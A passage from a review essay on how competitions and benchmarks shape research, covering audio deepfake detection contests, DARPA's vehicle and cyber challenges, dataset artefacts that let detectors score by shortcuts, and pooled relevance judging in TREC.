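| XLS-R-SLS | 7.07% | 17.60% | 27.10% |
| SSL-AASIST | 9.18% | 19.57% | 23.25% |

The detector that did worst on Dia2 and Maya1 did best on MeloTTS, so a test with only one of these generators would have given a misleading ranking. The equal error rates also understate how hard detection is in practice. To accept no more than 1% of MeloTTS fakes, a user of XLS-R-SLS would have to reject 85.3% of genuine recordings. SSL-AASIST had an error rate of only 0.82% on the telephone task from ASVspoof 2021.

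In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight downloadable detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten generators, most of them from 2025. The best had an equal error rate of 28.98%, and four had rates of 47% or more, close to the 50% that guessing gives. The test is flawed because Sharma and Wang added noise and compression only to the fakes, so a detector could benefit from treating noise as a sign of fakery. But the best detector's rate was still 26.7% on the unprocessed fakes. Both that detector and one of the four close to guessing had trained on ASVspoof 5 data, so more recent training attacks evidently don't guarantee a better detector.

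Some of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Singh and colleagues work for UncovAI and report near-perfect results for its detector. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 downloadable detectors scored between 47.63% and 62.89% accuracy on a recent benchmark, where guessing would give about 50%, and Neural Defend has an interest in that claim. But Sharma and Wang, who are university researchers, found about equally bad results for free detectors. It is less clear how well commercial detectors handle the newest generators, because most of the good results come from the detectors' makers or from older test data.

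### Can organisers ever cover enough attacks?

Berisha and colleagues argue that no finite training set can be enough, because a detector has to work across combinations of many devices, rooms, compression methods, speaking styles, languages and attack tools. Ten devices, ten rooms, ten compression methods and ten attack tools make 10,000 combinations, and one more attack tool adds another 1,000. Researchers can collect data for only a small part of this space, and some of it, such as private banking calls, is practically out of reach. They call the growing gap "coverage debt". Attackers look for the combinations that nobody has covered, so a detector's security depends on its worst performance, which an average score hides.

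To support the argument, they reanalysed results for one strong detector on more than 160 sets of fakes released between 2019 and 2024, each paired with nine sets of genuine speech. Errors were low for the 2019 and 2021 fakes, still modest for 2022 and much higher for 2024. The rise was largest when the genuine speech came from meetings, interviews and social media, and smallest for read speech. ASVspoof 5 used read speech, so even its more varied recordings may have been among the easier ones for detectors.

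The multiplication holds only if a detector needs examples of every combination. It would need far fewer if what it learned from one device or attack also applied to others. Berisha and colleagues reply that speech recognition can build on stable features of human speech, while fake detection depends on small differences that vary between generators and shrink as the generators improve. They add that real and fake speech will eventually overlap so much that some errors become unavoidable, however much data a detector has.

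Results on In-The-Wild suggest that detectors can learn more general patterns than this argument allows. Beheshti and colleagues trained a detector on the 2019 ASVspoof data, but built it on XLS-R, a model already trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. Its error rate on In-The-Wild was 4.94%, compared with 34.8% for AASIST. The 4.94% is somewhat optimistic, because they used In-The-Wild and other test sets to choose which layers of XLS-R to use. But an earlier detector that used all the layers and the same training data had an error rate of 6.90%, so most of the improvement did not require examples of new attacks. XLS-R's earlier training on a wide range of human speech seems to have made up for the narrow range of fakes in the ASVspoof data.

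In-The-Wild dates from 2022, and other detectors that used XLS-R had trouble with newer generators. These were Berisha and colleagues' detector and two of the three that Singh and colleagues tested.

ASVspoof's record also counts against the most pessimistic reading. The organisers widened the range of speakers, recording conditions and attacks, and entrants still brought the error rate well below that of older detectors. King judges most of the 2024 systems to be better than the best of 2021. Not all of this improvement came from wider coverage, though. The 2021 rules barred pre-trained speech models, which researchers showed after the round lowered error rates. The organisers permitted them in the open condition in 2024, where the winner's error rate was less than a third of the closed-condition winner's.

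The coverage argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about how to use detectors than as a prediction that better data won't help. When a decision matters, Berisha and colleagues recommend weighing a detector's score with other evidence, including where the recording came from.

Organisers who widen a test also need teams to enter it. A 2024 competition on detecting fake singing had one track with clean, controlled recordings and another with recordings from websites where users upload their own material. King reports that 77 teams entered the first track and none entered the second.

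### Fraud against people, and partly edited speech

Many voice frauds involve no speaker verification. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) recounts a 2019 case in which criminals used a cloned voice to impersonate the chief executive of a British energy company's parent firm and obtained a transfer of $243,000. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup authorised $25 million in transfers during a video call in which every other participant was fake. People are poor at noticing such fakes. In one large experiment described in the survey, listeners correctly identified about 73% of fake recordings. In another, which used clones from a commercial service, listeners were right about whether a voice was artificial only about 60% of the time.

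The ASVspoof organisers have begun to address fakes meant to deceive people. Since 2021 they have included a task without speaker verification, and in the scenario for the 2024 main track, the attacker posts fakes on social media for people to hear. But they still tested the attacks on software. A frightened parent on a bad phone line may believe a clone that verification software would reject, and organisers who select or tune attacks by their effect on software could miss such clones.

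Entrants also score complete recordings, but a warning about a fraudulent phone call is most useful during the call. Singh and colleagues note that most detection systems assume the whole recording is available and that little research has been done on detecting fakes in live speech.

Partly edited speech fits the format poorly for a different reason. Someone who wants to misrepresent a politician can replace a few words in a genuine speech. Most of the recording is then real, but ASVspoof's attacks are fake from beginning to end. Audio Deep Synthesis Detection (ADD), a separate series that began in 2022 with Mandarin speech, included a task with partly fake recordings. King reports that the best equal error rates on this task were below 5%, compared with above 20% for entirely fake speech mixed with background noise and music. The results come from one dataset and show only that systems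 could tell whether a recording contained an edit. In 2023 the ADD organisers added a task in which entrants had to find the altered part.

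## What is left out so that an event can be run and scored

A prize event has to be safe, end on schedule and produce a winner that the losers will accept, so its organisers leave out whatever they cannot stage on those terms. ASVspoof's organisers could send teams any recording they were able to make, but DARPA had to put driverless vehicles on a course with spectators nearby, and later to let hostile programs attack one another. It left pedestrians out of its vehicle races and ran its first security contest on an operating system built for it. The same events also brought people and money to problems that other research programmes were not solving.

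### Three vehicle races

Congress wanted a third of the US military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. In *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) recall a consensus that existing research programmes could not deliver the technology. They built Boss, the car that won the last of the three races DARPA held in response.

| Race | Course | Started | Finished | First prize |
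|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | None | $1 million, not awarded |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, four of them within the ten-hour limit | $2 million |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | About 53 miles on a former air base | 11 | 6, three of them without human help | $2 million |

The desert races were easy to score. DARPA's *Rules* for 2004 offered the whole prize to the team with the best corrected time within ten hours. The best vehicle covered 7.4 miles. According to an early draft of the rules, the course would be free of other motor vehicles. In a later draft, DARPA promised only to try to clear it and required vehicles to be able to avoid collisions. Both drafts allowed vehicles to ignore traffic signs and signals. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) describes a course with no moving obstacles.

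In 2007 DARPA made traffic the main difficulty. Eighty-nine teams applied, and DARPA invited 35 to eight days of qualifying tests. The vehicles merged into traffic, steered between parked cars, took their turn at four-way stops and found a way around blocked roads. In the final, 11 robots shared the streets with 30 cars driven by professionals, according to DARPA's account.

DARPA converted dangerous or illegal driving into time penalties, so speed alone no longer decided the winner. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) describes 150 officials judging the vehicles by the California Driver Handbook. Boss took 4 hours and 10 minutes, about 19 minutes less than Stanford University's car. Only four of the six finishers met the six-hour limit, according to *Multiagent Interactions in Urban Driving* (Beeson, O'Quin and colleagues, 2008).

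### How the format shaped the vehicles

Urmson, Baker and colleagues list what the course lacked: pedestrians, traffic lights, adversarial drivers and bumper-to-bumper traffic. The 2008 paper also lists varied weather as missing. Beeson and colleagues thought the course was more suburban than urban. These limits were not secret, and before the final, Scientific American joked that the vehicles would not have to contend with pedestrians wearing iPods or unpredictable taxi drivers.

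DARPA also gave every team a detailed digital map a day or two before the final. The team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built its car, Talos, to find the road with its own sensors, because DARPA's original description had promised only a sparse map. Talos completed a qualifying course this way. Leonard, How and colleagues write in *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle* that once it became clear that the final would not test this ability, the team added about 100 points to the map to "improve our competitive chances". Talos still gave priority to its sensors, but the added points made it less dependent on an ability that the event turned out not to reward.

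Boss's makers also designed for the event. They relied mainly on lasers and radar, partly because of their own skills and partly because they expected direct measurements of distance and speed to matter more in this race than the richer images from cameras. Boss classified anything in a lane or parking lot that had recently moved as a vehicle. That rule would have misclassified a pedestrian walking in the road, but the course had no pedestrians, and the rule worked well enough for Boss to win.

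The ban on human help had a similar effect. In Route Fifty's *Drive time* (2007), Norman Whitaker, who managed the race for DARPA, defends the ban by arguing that teams pursuing the hardest goal would solve many easier problems along the way. That is true of some easier versions of the task, but sharing control between a person and a machine is a separate problem. Urmson, Baker and colleagues write that the race made this problem irrelevant, though they expected it to become critically important. Even in the race, Boss might have asked for help three times, which its makers estimate would have saved about 15 minutes.

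### Safety measures that altered the test

DARPA fenced the courses with concrete barriers, and in the final a chase car followed each robot so that its driver could stop the robot by radio. These precautions made the event possible, but they also changed what the vehicles had to do. On one qualifying course, the barriers stood at the edges of the lanes. The narrow lanes and a mistake in its team's map made Boss, one of the robots, stop for about 20 seconds and then cross the centre line.

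On another course a software bug sent Boss backwards, and DARPA paused it. The pause happened to clear the faulty instruction, and Boss recovered correctly when it met the same obstacle again. Just before the final began, a giant television screen for spectators apparently jammed Boss's satellite positioning, and officials had to switch the screen off. During the final, a pause stopped Boss mid-swerve beside a barrier, where it turned its wheels for about a minute before finding a way out. Some of a vehicle's gains and losses therefore came from how the event was run and had little to do with how well the vehicle drove.

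### Did the omissions matter on real roads?

One later crash involved both a pedestrian and shared control. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and kept changing its classification of her. The board said the probable cause was that the human operator was looking at her phone instead of watching the road.

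The crash confirms that the omitted problems were hard, but it is poor evidence that the Urban Challenge delayed work on them. It happened more than ten years after the event, and the winning team had named both problems in print by 2009. Any company that wanted to sell rides in a city also had to deal with pedestrians, whatever DARPA had tested.

The final also revealed a problem that the qualifying tests had not. Talos sorted objects into moving and stationary ones, without trying to recognise vehicles. It treated anything slower than 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) as stationary, because sensor noise made fixed objects seem to creep. Leonard and colleagues say this worked well in the qualifying tests. In the final, Talos tried to pass Cornell University's car, Skynet, which had stopped at an intersection. Skynet started moving again, and the two collided at low speed.

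In *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, a joint investigation by the two teams, Fletcher, Teller and colleagues list seven collisions or close calls between robots that day and conclude that the cars could not anticipate what other drivers intended. DARPA's human traffic drivers had trouble with the robots too. They could not make eye contact with them, so they watched the robots' front wheels for a sign of where they would go next. MIT's team had considered simulating encounters between robots but ran out of time. The live event, with eleven independently built vehicles, produced situations that nobody had scripted, which a fixed test set cannot do.

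### An operating system with seven system calls

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA asked for systems that could find and repair security flaws without human help. Seven finalists competed in Las Vegas in August 2016 for a first prize of $2 million, according to DARPA's *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style*. Each system received unfamiliar compiled programs and had to construct inputs that triggered their flaws and deploy repaired versions. In the final, the systems also attacked one another's copies.

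Under DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014), entrants could not easily win by damaging the software. In the qualifying round, an entrant scored nothing unless it removed a flaw from at least one program and kept some of that program's functions working. The round also graded patches on running time, memory use and size, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016).

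All the programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest. Programs use system calls to ask the operating system for services, such as sending data over a network. DECREE had seven system calls, while Linux, on which it was based, has more than 300. DECREE also had no threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) and no memory shared between programs. Intel's *Simics Software Automates Cyber Grand Challenge Validation* says the simplification made the challenge feasible. DARPA said safety was another aim. It described DECREE as incompatible with any other software in the world, so an attack developed for the contest would not work directly against a real computer.

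The design removed whole classes of flaw. Without threads, for example, two parts of a program cannot corrupt data by changing it at the same moment. According to Legitimate Business Syndicate's technical documentation, the design let authors plant memory-corruption flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. These flaws are common and dangerous, but a contest built around them reveals little about others, such as a website's failure to check a user's password.

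The rules also excluded defences that required changes to the operating system or hardware, even though protections built into operating systems and processors are among the main defences against memory corruption. DARPA presented this restriction as realistic, since network defenders often have to work with the machines as they are.

The artificial programs had one large advantage over real software, because their planted flaws were known. *cb-multios*, a later adaptation of them for ordinary operating systems, includes correct patches, tests of each program's functions and inputs that trigger the planted flaws, so a researcher can count the flaws that a tool misses and the functions that its patches break. Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) suggests that this collection may prove the most useful result of the contest. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand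 Challenge* archive, the competing systems also found and fixed flaws that the programs' authors had not intended, so they did more than recognise a fixed set of planted patterns. ForAllSecure, the winning company, went on to sell its system for testing ordinary software.

### Planted flaws in real software

DARPA dropped the artificial operating system for the AI Cyber Challenge, which it announced in August 2023 and concluded in August 2025. Teams built automatic systems that used language models, and the targets were widely used open-source programs written in C and Java. The organisers still planted flaws in these programs, because nobody knows how many real flaws a program contains, so nobody can calculate what share of them a system has missed. If the organisers plant 40 flaws and a system finds 30, they know it has missed a quarter of the planted ones.

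In the final, a team could earn up to six points for a patch and up to two for demonstrating a flaw, so a team that only found flaws could not expect to win. DARPA reported that the seven finalists together found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for those. Each task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million.

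The emphasis on patching looks wise in hindsight. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its AI models have found in other people's software, and Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that these flaws were being found faster than they were being fixed.

An automatic contest could not include the work of software maintainers, which many of these fixes may be waiting on. In the challenge, a patch succeeded if it stopped the attack and the program still passed its tests. In real use, a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to read the report, decide whether to trust the patch, release a new version and persuade users to install it. It is unclear from the ledger how much of the delay this work causes, since some reports were presumably recent and some may have come without a usable patch. DARPA had seen part of the problem and set aside a further $1.4 million for teams that got their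 systems adopted in software that matters to critical infrastructure.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

DARPA told Congress that prizes let it reach beyond the existing community of autonomous-vehicle researchers. The 89 applications in 2007 fit that claim, but they don't show what the applicants would otherwise have done. According to Wikipedia's 2006 article on the races, robot cars had already made long road trips in 1995, so people were working on the problem before the races began. Leonard and colleagues credit the competitions with moving research and researchers from mobile robotics and related disciplines into road vehicles. That shift helps a neglected problem but somewhat sets back the work those people put aside.

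The improvement between the first two races is better evidence. Sandstorm, the Carnegie Mellon vehicle that went furthest in 2004, completed all 132 miles of the second race nineteen months later. Sensors and computers did not improve nearly enough in that time to explain the difference. Some of the improvement must come from extra preparation, since the teams had only about a year before the first race. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the money from that of a fixed deadline and a public test.

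One sensor has a more direct link to the races. Velodyne made loudspeakers when its founder, David Hall, entered the 2004 race. He then built a spinning laser scanner that measures distances in every direction, and ran it on his own vehicle in the 2005 race. By 2007 a commercial version was the main sensor on Boss and central to how Talos detected vehicles and hazards. A loudspeaker company probably would not have built such a device at that time without the races. Industry also recruited people from the teams. In 2009 Google started its self-driving car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, and hired Chris Urmson from Boss's.

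Funding is harder to interpret. DARPA gave teams no research money for the first two races, so they had to find sponsors, and much of the sponsors' money would probably not have gone to driverless vehicles otherwise. For 2007, DARPA (2006) offered selected teams up to $1 million each for development, so it is impossible to say how much of the result an ordinary grant would have produced. Researchers could test the effect of the races better by following the teams that narrowly failed to qualify, or by comparing driverless vehicles with a similar robotics problem for which nobody offered a prize. Without such a comparison, we can reasonably conclude that the races sped up the field, but not by how many years.

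Automatic flaw-finding would very likely have arrived without the AI Cyber Challenge, since by 2026 AI companies were finding flaws with general-purpose models they had built for other reasons. The prize is more likely to have made a difference to patching. A company can gain publicity by finding a flaw in someone else's program, but has less to gain from the slow work of repairing it. DARPA paid for that work and required the finalists to publish their systems, so maintainers who didn't take part can still use the results.

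## How flaws in the data let systems score well without solving the problem

In the 2019 ASVspoof data, genuine recordings usually began with a longer silence than fakes. A model given only the length of that silence classified up to 85% of recordings correctly. Detecting fake speech was the right task, but the data let a system do well at it without examining any speech. An accidental feature that reveals the right answer is an artefact, and a rule that a system learns from it instead of the intended ability is a shortcut.

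### From artefact to shortcut

Artefacts arise because the two classes in a dataset come from different processes. People who record speech start the machine before they talk, stop it afterwards and pause for breath in between. In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues found that silence made up about 40% of a typical genuine recording in the 2019 data. Text-to-speech programs usually add no silence at either end, a difference that nobody planned. Their developers also often trim the silences from the training recordings, because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder.

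Suppose a training set has 100 genuine recordings and 100 fakes, and 90 of the genuine recordings but only 10 of the fakes begin with a long silence. The rule "a long silence means genuine" correctly classifies 180 of the 200 recordings, or 90%. Training adjusts a network to make fewer errors and doesn't favour a rule about voices over one about silence. If silence is easier to detect than the faint traces of synthesis, the network will tend to rely on it.

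A test set made the same way has the same imbalance, so the rule scores 90% there too. But if an attacker adds half a second of silence to every fake, the rule gets all 100 fakes wrong and its accuracy drops to 45%.

### Clicks and tones in the 2017 data

The data for the 2017 round, which was about replayed recordings, had several artefacts. Chettri and Sturm, in *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems*, found that some genuine recordings began with digital silence (a run of zeros), which the replayed ones lacked. The organisers released a corrected version of the data.

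For *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems* (2020), Chettri, Benetos and Sturm inspected every training and development recording in the corrected version by eye and ear. By then, researchers had published more than 60 papers using the 2017 data. About 19% of the genuine training recordings still began with more than 10 milliseconds of zeros, and no replayed recording did. A click occurred at the start of 36% of genuine training recordings but only 2% of replayed ones.

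The replayed recordings had an artefact of their own. To save work, their makers had joined many genuine recordings together with telephone keypad tones between them, replayed the whole series, and used the tones to split it back into separate recordings. Part of a tone survived in 46% of the replayed training recordings and in none of the genuine ones.

To find out which of these features mattered, Chettri and colleagues altered test recordings and reran five trained detectors on them, including one that followed the design of the best 2017 entry. When the researchers removed everything before and after the speech, the share of genuine test recordings that the detectors rejected rose by 22 to 40 percentage points. Removing the tones changed at most 2.2% of the decisions, even though every recording that contained them was fake.

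An attacker could also use the click to fool detectors. Chettri and colleagues copied a tenth of a second from the start of one genuine training recording and put it in front of the replayed test recordings. Of the 12,008 fakes in the test set, the detector based on the 2017 winner then accepted 4,909 that it had previously caught. A short burst of white noise fooled some of the detectors about as well, so an attacker would not need the original click.

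Retraining the detectors on trimmed speech raised one detector's equal error rate from 10.7% to 14.6%. The higher rate is probably a fairer estimate of how well that detector recognised replayed speech.

### Silence in the 2019 and 2021 data

Synthetic speech returned in 2019, and fake recordings again differed from real ones in how much silence they contained. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small network using only the length of the silence at the start of each recording. Its equal error rate on the test set was 15.1%. Most of the faking methods in the test set were new, but they also produced little silence, so the shortcut still worked. The network did better on the test set than on the development set, where its error rate was 31.1%.

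Müller and colleagues then tested full detectors with and without the silences at the start and end of each recording:

| Detector | Silences removed from | Equal error rate with silences | Equal error rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Training and test data | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| CNN | Training and test data | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | Training and test data | 8.3% | 27.3% |
| RawNet2 | Training and test data | 3.6% | 15.5% |
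| LSTM, separate experiment | Test data only | 7.4% | 35.3% |

Without silences, all four retrained detectors did worse than the small network had done using only the length of one silence, although RawNet2 was only slightly worse. This is hard to explain unless the detectors had relied heavily on silence.

Trimming a silence removes its content as well as shortening it, so the results don't show how much of the loss was due to length. Recorded silence contains breathing, room noise and microphone hiss, which a synthesiser may imitate badly. Müller and colleagues accept such differences as legitimate evidence of a fake. An attacker can change the length of a silence within seconds, but needs real recordings or a better synthesiser to imitate its content convincingly.

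In 2021 the organisers tested this question in the competition itself by removing the silences from a random selection of test recordings. They didn't tell the entrants and left the results out of the ranking. According to *ASVspoof 2021*, the ten best systems in each task did worse on these recordings. On computer-generated speech, performance fell more for text-to-speech than for voice conversion. That fits the explanation based on the length of the silences, because voice conversion starts from a real recording and keeps its pauses. But replay detectors also did worse, even though replaying a recording does not change the length of its silences, so they had probably been using the content of the silences.

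The organisers also tried scoring recordings only by their share of silence. This score separated the 2019 source's genuine recordings from fakes in two other speech collections with an equal error rate of 9.2%. But it separated them from *genuine* recordings in those collections almost as well, with error rates of 11.9% and 14.0%, so it indicated which collection a recording came from at least as much as whether it was fake.

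Reliance on silence probably contributed to the jump in error rates on that year's final deepfake test set. The winning entry had an error rate of 0.6% when the genuine recordings came from the 2019 collection and the fakes from the other two, but 23.4% when the genuine recordings came from one of those two. The organisers suspect that entrants' systems had partly learned to recognise genuine speech by the silences typical of the training data. The collections also differed in speakers and recording conditions, so silence may explain only part of the gap.

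### Planted cues and the 2024 repair

In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues planted artefacts in the 2019 data to test how readily a detector would learn them. In one experiment, they compressed all the fakes as MP3 files and left the genuine recordings alone, and the equal error rate of a simple statistical detector fell from 7.9% to zero. When they compressed the fakes in the training set but the genuine recordings in the test set, the rate rose to 97.9%, meaning that the detector got almost every recording wrong.

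Added white noise had the same effect, but changes in loudness made little difference to this detector. Shim and colleagues altered every recording in a class, which creates a much stronger cue than most accidental artefacts do, so accidental ones may have a smaller effect.

Before releasing the ASVspoof 5 data, the organisers checked five features of the recordings for artefacts: peak loudness, total length, average energy, and the silences at the start and end. For one text-to-speech program, peak loudness alone separated fakes from genuine recordings almost perfectly, because the program scaled all its output to the same maximum. The organisers therefore scaled all the test recordings to one peak, cut the silences at random points and kept a random excerpt of four to ten seconds. After these changes, none of the five features was much use on its own for detecting fakes. The organisers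 treated the development set similarly but left the training set unchanged, to encourage entrants to find methods that avoid shortcuts.

A detector trained on those data can therefore still learn the shortcut, which the test will then penalise. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) found that adding the ASVspoof 5 training set to the 2019 one made silence an even better clue to the right answer in the combined training data.

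They also define a shortcut more exactly, by two conditions. The accidental feature must correlate with the label in the training data, and the detector's internal representation of a recording must depend on that feature even when the traces of synthesis stay the same. If *Z* is the traces of synthesis, *C* the accidental feature and *R* the representation, then a detector without the shortcut has *R* independent of *C* given *Z*. This definition distinguishes a shortcut from an ordinary distribution shift, such as a phone line that degrades real and fake speech alike and makes almost any detector worse.

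To test for the second condition, Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of recordings. They measured the result with a weighted error cost similar to the one ASVspoof used for its 2024 ranking. For a detector trained on the 2019 data in a standard way, noise at the start of the fakes raised the cost from 0.004 to about 0.27. For a second detector, trained on the ASVspoof 5 data as well, the cost rose from 0.006 to about 0.12, so the extra data reduced the dependence on silence but didn't remove it.

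Rubio and colleagues trained other detectors on recordings with randomly trimmed silences, added noise and other distortions. They describe these detectors as fully decoupled from the shortcut, which seems too strong, because the cost of the one trained on 2019 data still rose from 0.20 to about 0.29 in the same test. That detector was far less sensitive to added noise, but it performed much worse on unaltered 2019 recordings and also had a higher cost on the 2021 data. The test is severe, since the detectors were built for inputs of about four seconds, and some of the drop in performance may come simply from how unusual the altered recordings are.

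### Simulated attacks on a simulated network

Computer security researchers had met the same problem earlier. In 1998 and 1999, MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran evaluations for DARPA of intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic and raise an alarm when they find an attack. Because real traffic contains private messages and nobody can be sure of labelling every attack in it, the laboratory generated artificial traffic, modelled on an Air Force base's, and launched known attacks into it.

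In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh objected that the laboratory had not shown that its harmless traffic would set off false alarms at a realistic rate. Real networks are full of faulty software and malformed messages that look suspicious. If the simulation included too little of either, the systems would seem more precise than they were. He worked mainly from published descriptions of the evaluations, so he could show that the evidence was missing but not how wrong the results were.

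In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (2003), Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university server. They found one artefact in a counter that the sender sets in every internet packet and each router lowers by one. Most harmless packets in the simulation had a value of 127 or 254, while 126 and 253 occurred only in hostile traffic, probably because the attacks came from machines one step further away on the test network. A system could raise an alarm at 126 or 253 without recognising anything about an attack.

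When Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the simulation, the five detection methods they tested found fewer attacks, but for more plausible reasons. The real traffic came from a single university department and may differ from traffic on an Air Force base. This limitation matters little for the packet counter, because its values would not identify attackers on any real network.

The 1998 data stayed in use for years after the organisers of KDD Cup 99, a data-mining contest, turned them into a table of about five million training connections, each described by 41 features. The packet counter artefact did not carry over, because the counter was not among the features, but the table had other faults. Tavallaee and colleagues, in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009), found that about 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. They trained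 21 classifiers, and all 21 correctly classified the same 86% of the test records. A high score on such data is weak evidence that a system works well, because most of the test is easy and repetitive.

Researchers were still using the KDD Cup data more than a decade after McHugh's critique. Özgür and Erdem counted 149 journal articles from 2010 to 2015 that used it. The data was free, labelled and familiar, and researchers proposing a new method needed scores that reviewers could compare with earlier ones.

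### Texture and backgrounds in ImageNet

Photographs offer shortcuts too, since cows usually stand on grass and boats float on water. Xiao and colleagues found in *Noise or Signal* (2020) that ImageNet classifiers could often name the object in a picture from the background alone. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, chose it about 22% of the time.

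Higher ImageNet scores did not necessarily make the problem worse. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tended to depend less on backgrounds. By 2023 a much larger Google model, ViT-22B, chose shape over texture 87% of the time. Leading models now learn from far more varied images and text than ImageNet contains, so the texture result does not show what they get wrong today.

### Three ways to look for shortcuts

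The easiest way to check for such flaws is a partial-input baseline, a simple model given only a part of the data that should not be enough to solve the task. Müller and colleagues' silence-length network is an example. If the baseline does well, the data contain an artefact, but that doesn't prove that full systems use it, as the keypad tones in the 2017 data show. A poor result doesn't rule out artefacts either, because the baseline tests only the feature that someone thought of, and a large network may combine several features that are useless separately.

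Researchers can find out whether a trained system uses a feature by changing that feature and checking whether the system's decisions change, but it is hard to change nothing else. When Rubio and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies from both genuine and fake recordings, every detector got much worse, including those trained to ignore silence. They concluded that they had removed real evidence of synthesis, not a shortcut. Retraining on the altered data, as Müller and colleagues did, rules out the possibility that the system failed only because the input was unfamiliar. It doesn't show whether the lost information was legitimate evidence.

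Researchers can run a cross-dataset test, in which a system trained on one collection is tested on another, without guessing which feature is at fault. But the test can't identify that feature, and a low score may simply reflect different microphones or compression. A high score can also mislead if both collections have the same artefact. *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* (Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in two widely used collections of fake videos, FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M. In both, the fakes began with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence and the real videos did not, the reverse of the pattern in ASVspoof. The length of the silence alone gave an AUC above 98% on either collection, so a detector that had learned this shortcut on one could have passed a test on the other.

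In addition to running this baseline, Smeu and colleagues trimmed the silence from the AV-Deepfake1M test videos. One detector's AUC fell from 99.2% to 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. RawNet2's fell from 99.9% to 88.1%, so it had evidently learned to use other cues as well. A third detector scored the same with and without the silence because it was trained only on real videos and could not learn to associate silence with fakes. However, its AUC on this collection was only 52.9%, so it could not detect the fakes.

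Once organisers know about an artefact, they can build a check for it into the test set. Researchers still use the 2021 recordings without silences for this purpose; *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) is one example. This protects new detectors against a shortcut that the field took several years to notice, but not against shortcuts nobody has thought to remove.

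## How judging only what entrants submit hides what they all miss

To score a search competition, organisers need an answer key that lists the relevant documents for each request, but nobody can read all of a large collection to make one. TREC usually uses pooling, in which assessors read only the documents that entrants ranked highly and all others count as irrelevant. Pooling made large test collections practical, but it hides any relevant document that every entrant missed.

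### From ranked lists to an answer key

TREC-8, the collection NIST built in 1999, has about 525,000 news and government documents and 50 topics. Judging every document for every topic would have taken some 26 million judgements. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes how NIST chose which documents to judge. Forty-one teams submitted 129 runs. For each topic, NIST took the first 100 documents from each of 71 runs and merged them into one pool, removing duplicates. An assessor then marked each document in the pool as relevant or not. The assessors made 86,830 judgements, about 0.3% of the possible total, and found 4,728 relevant documents.

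Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a system retrieves. Pooling can distort both. Suppose a researcher tests a new system on an old collection. Eight of its first ten documents are relevant, but no entrant had found three of the eight, so those three count as irrelevant:

| System | Relevant in first ten | Of these, in the key | Scored precision | True precision |
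|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original entrant | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| New system | 8 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Judging only what entrants submit can rank a better system below a worse one. It also overstates recall when every entrant misses some relevant documents. If the key lists 40 relevant documents and an entrant finds 30 of them, its measured recall is 0.75. If ten more exist that nobody found, its true recall is only 0.6.

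### Leaving out one team at a time

In *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998), Zobel examined TREC's early collections for this problem. He concluded that recall estimates were too high and that many relevant documents had probably gone unfound, but that comparisons between systems seemed reliable. Slides on the TREC website suggest why both could be true. When researchers looked for the missing documents, they found them spread very unevenly across topics but roughly evenly across systems, so leaving them out should not change the systems' order.

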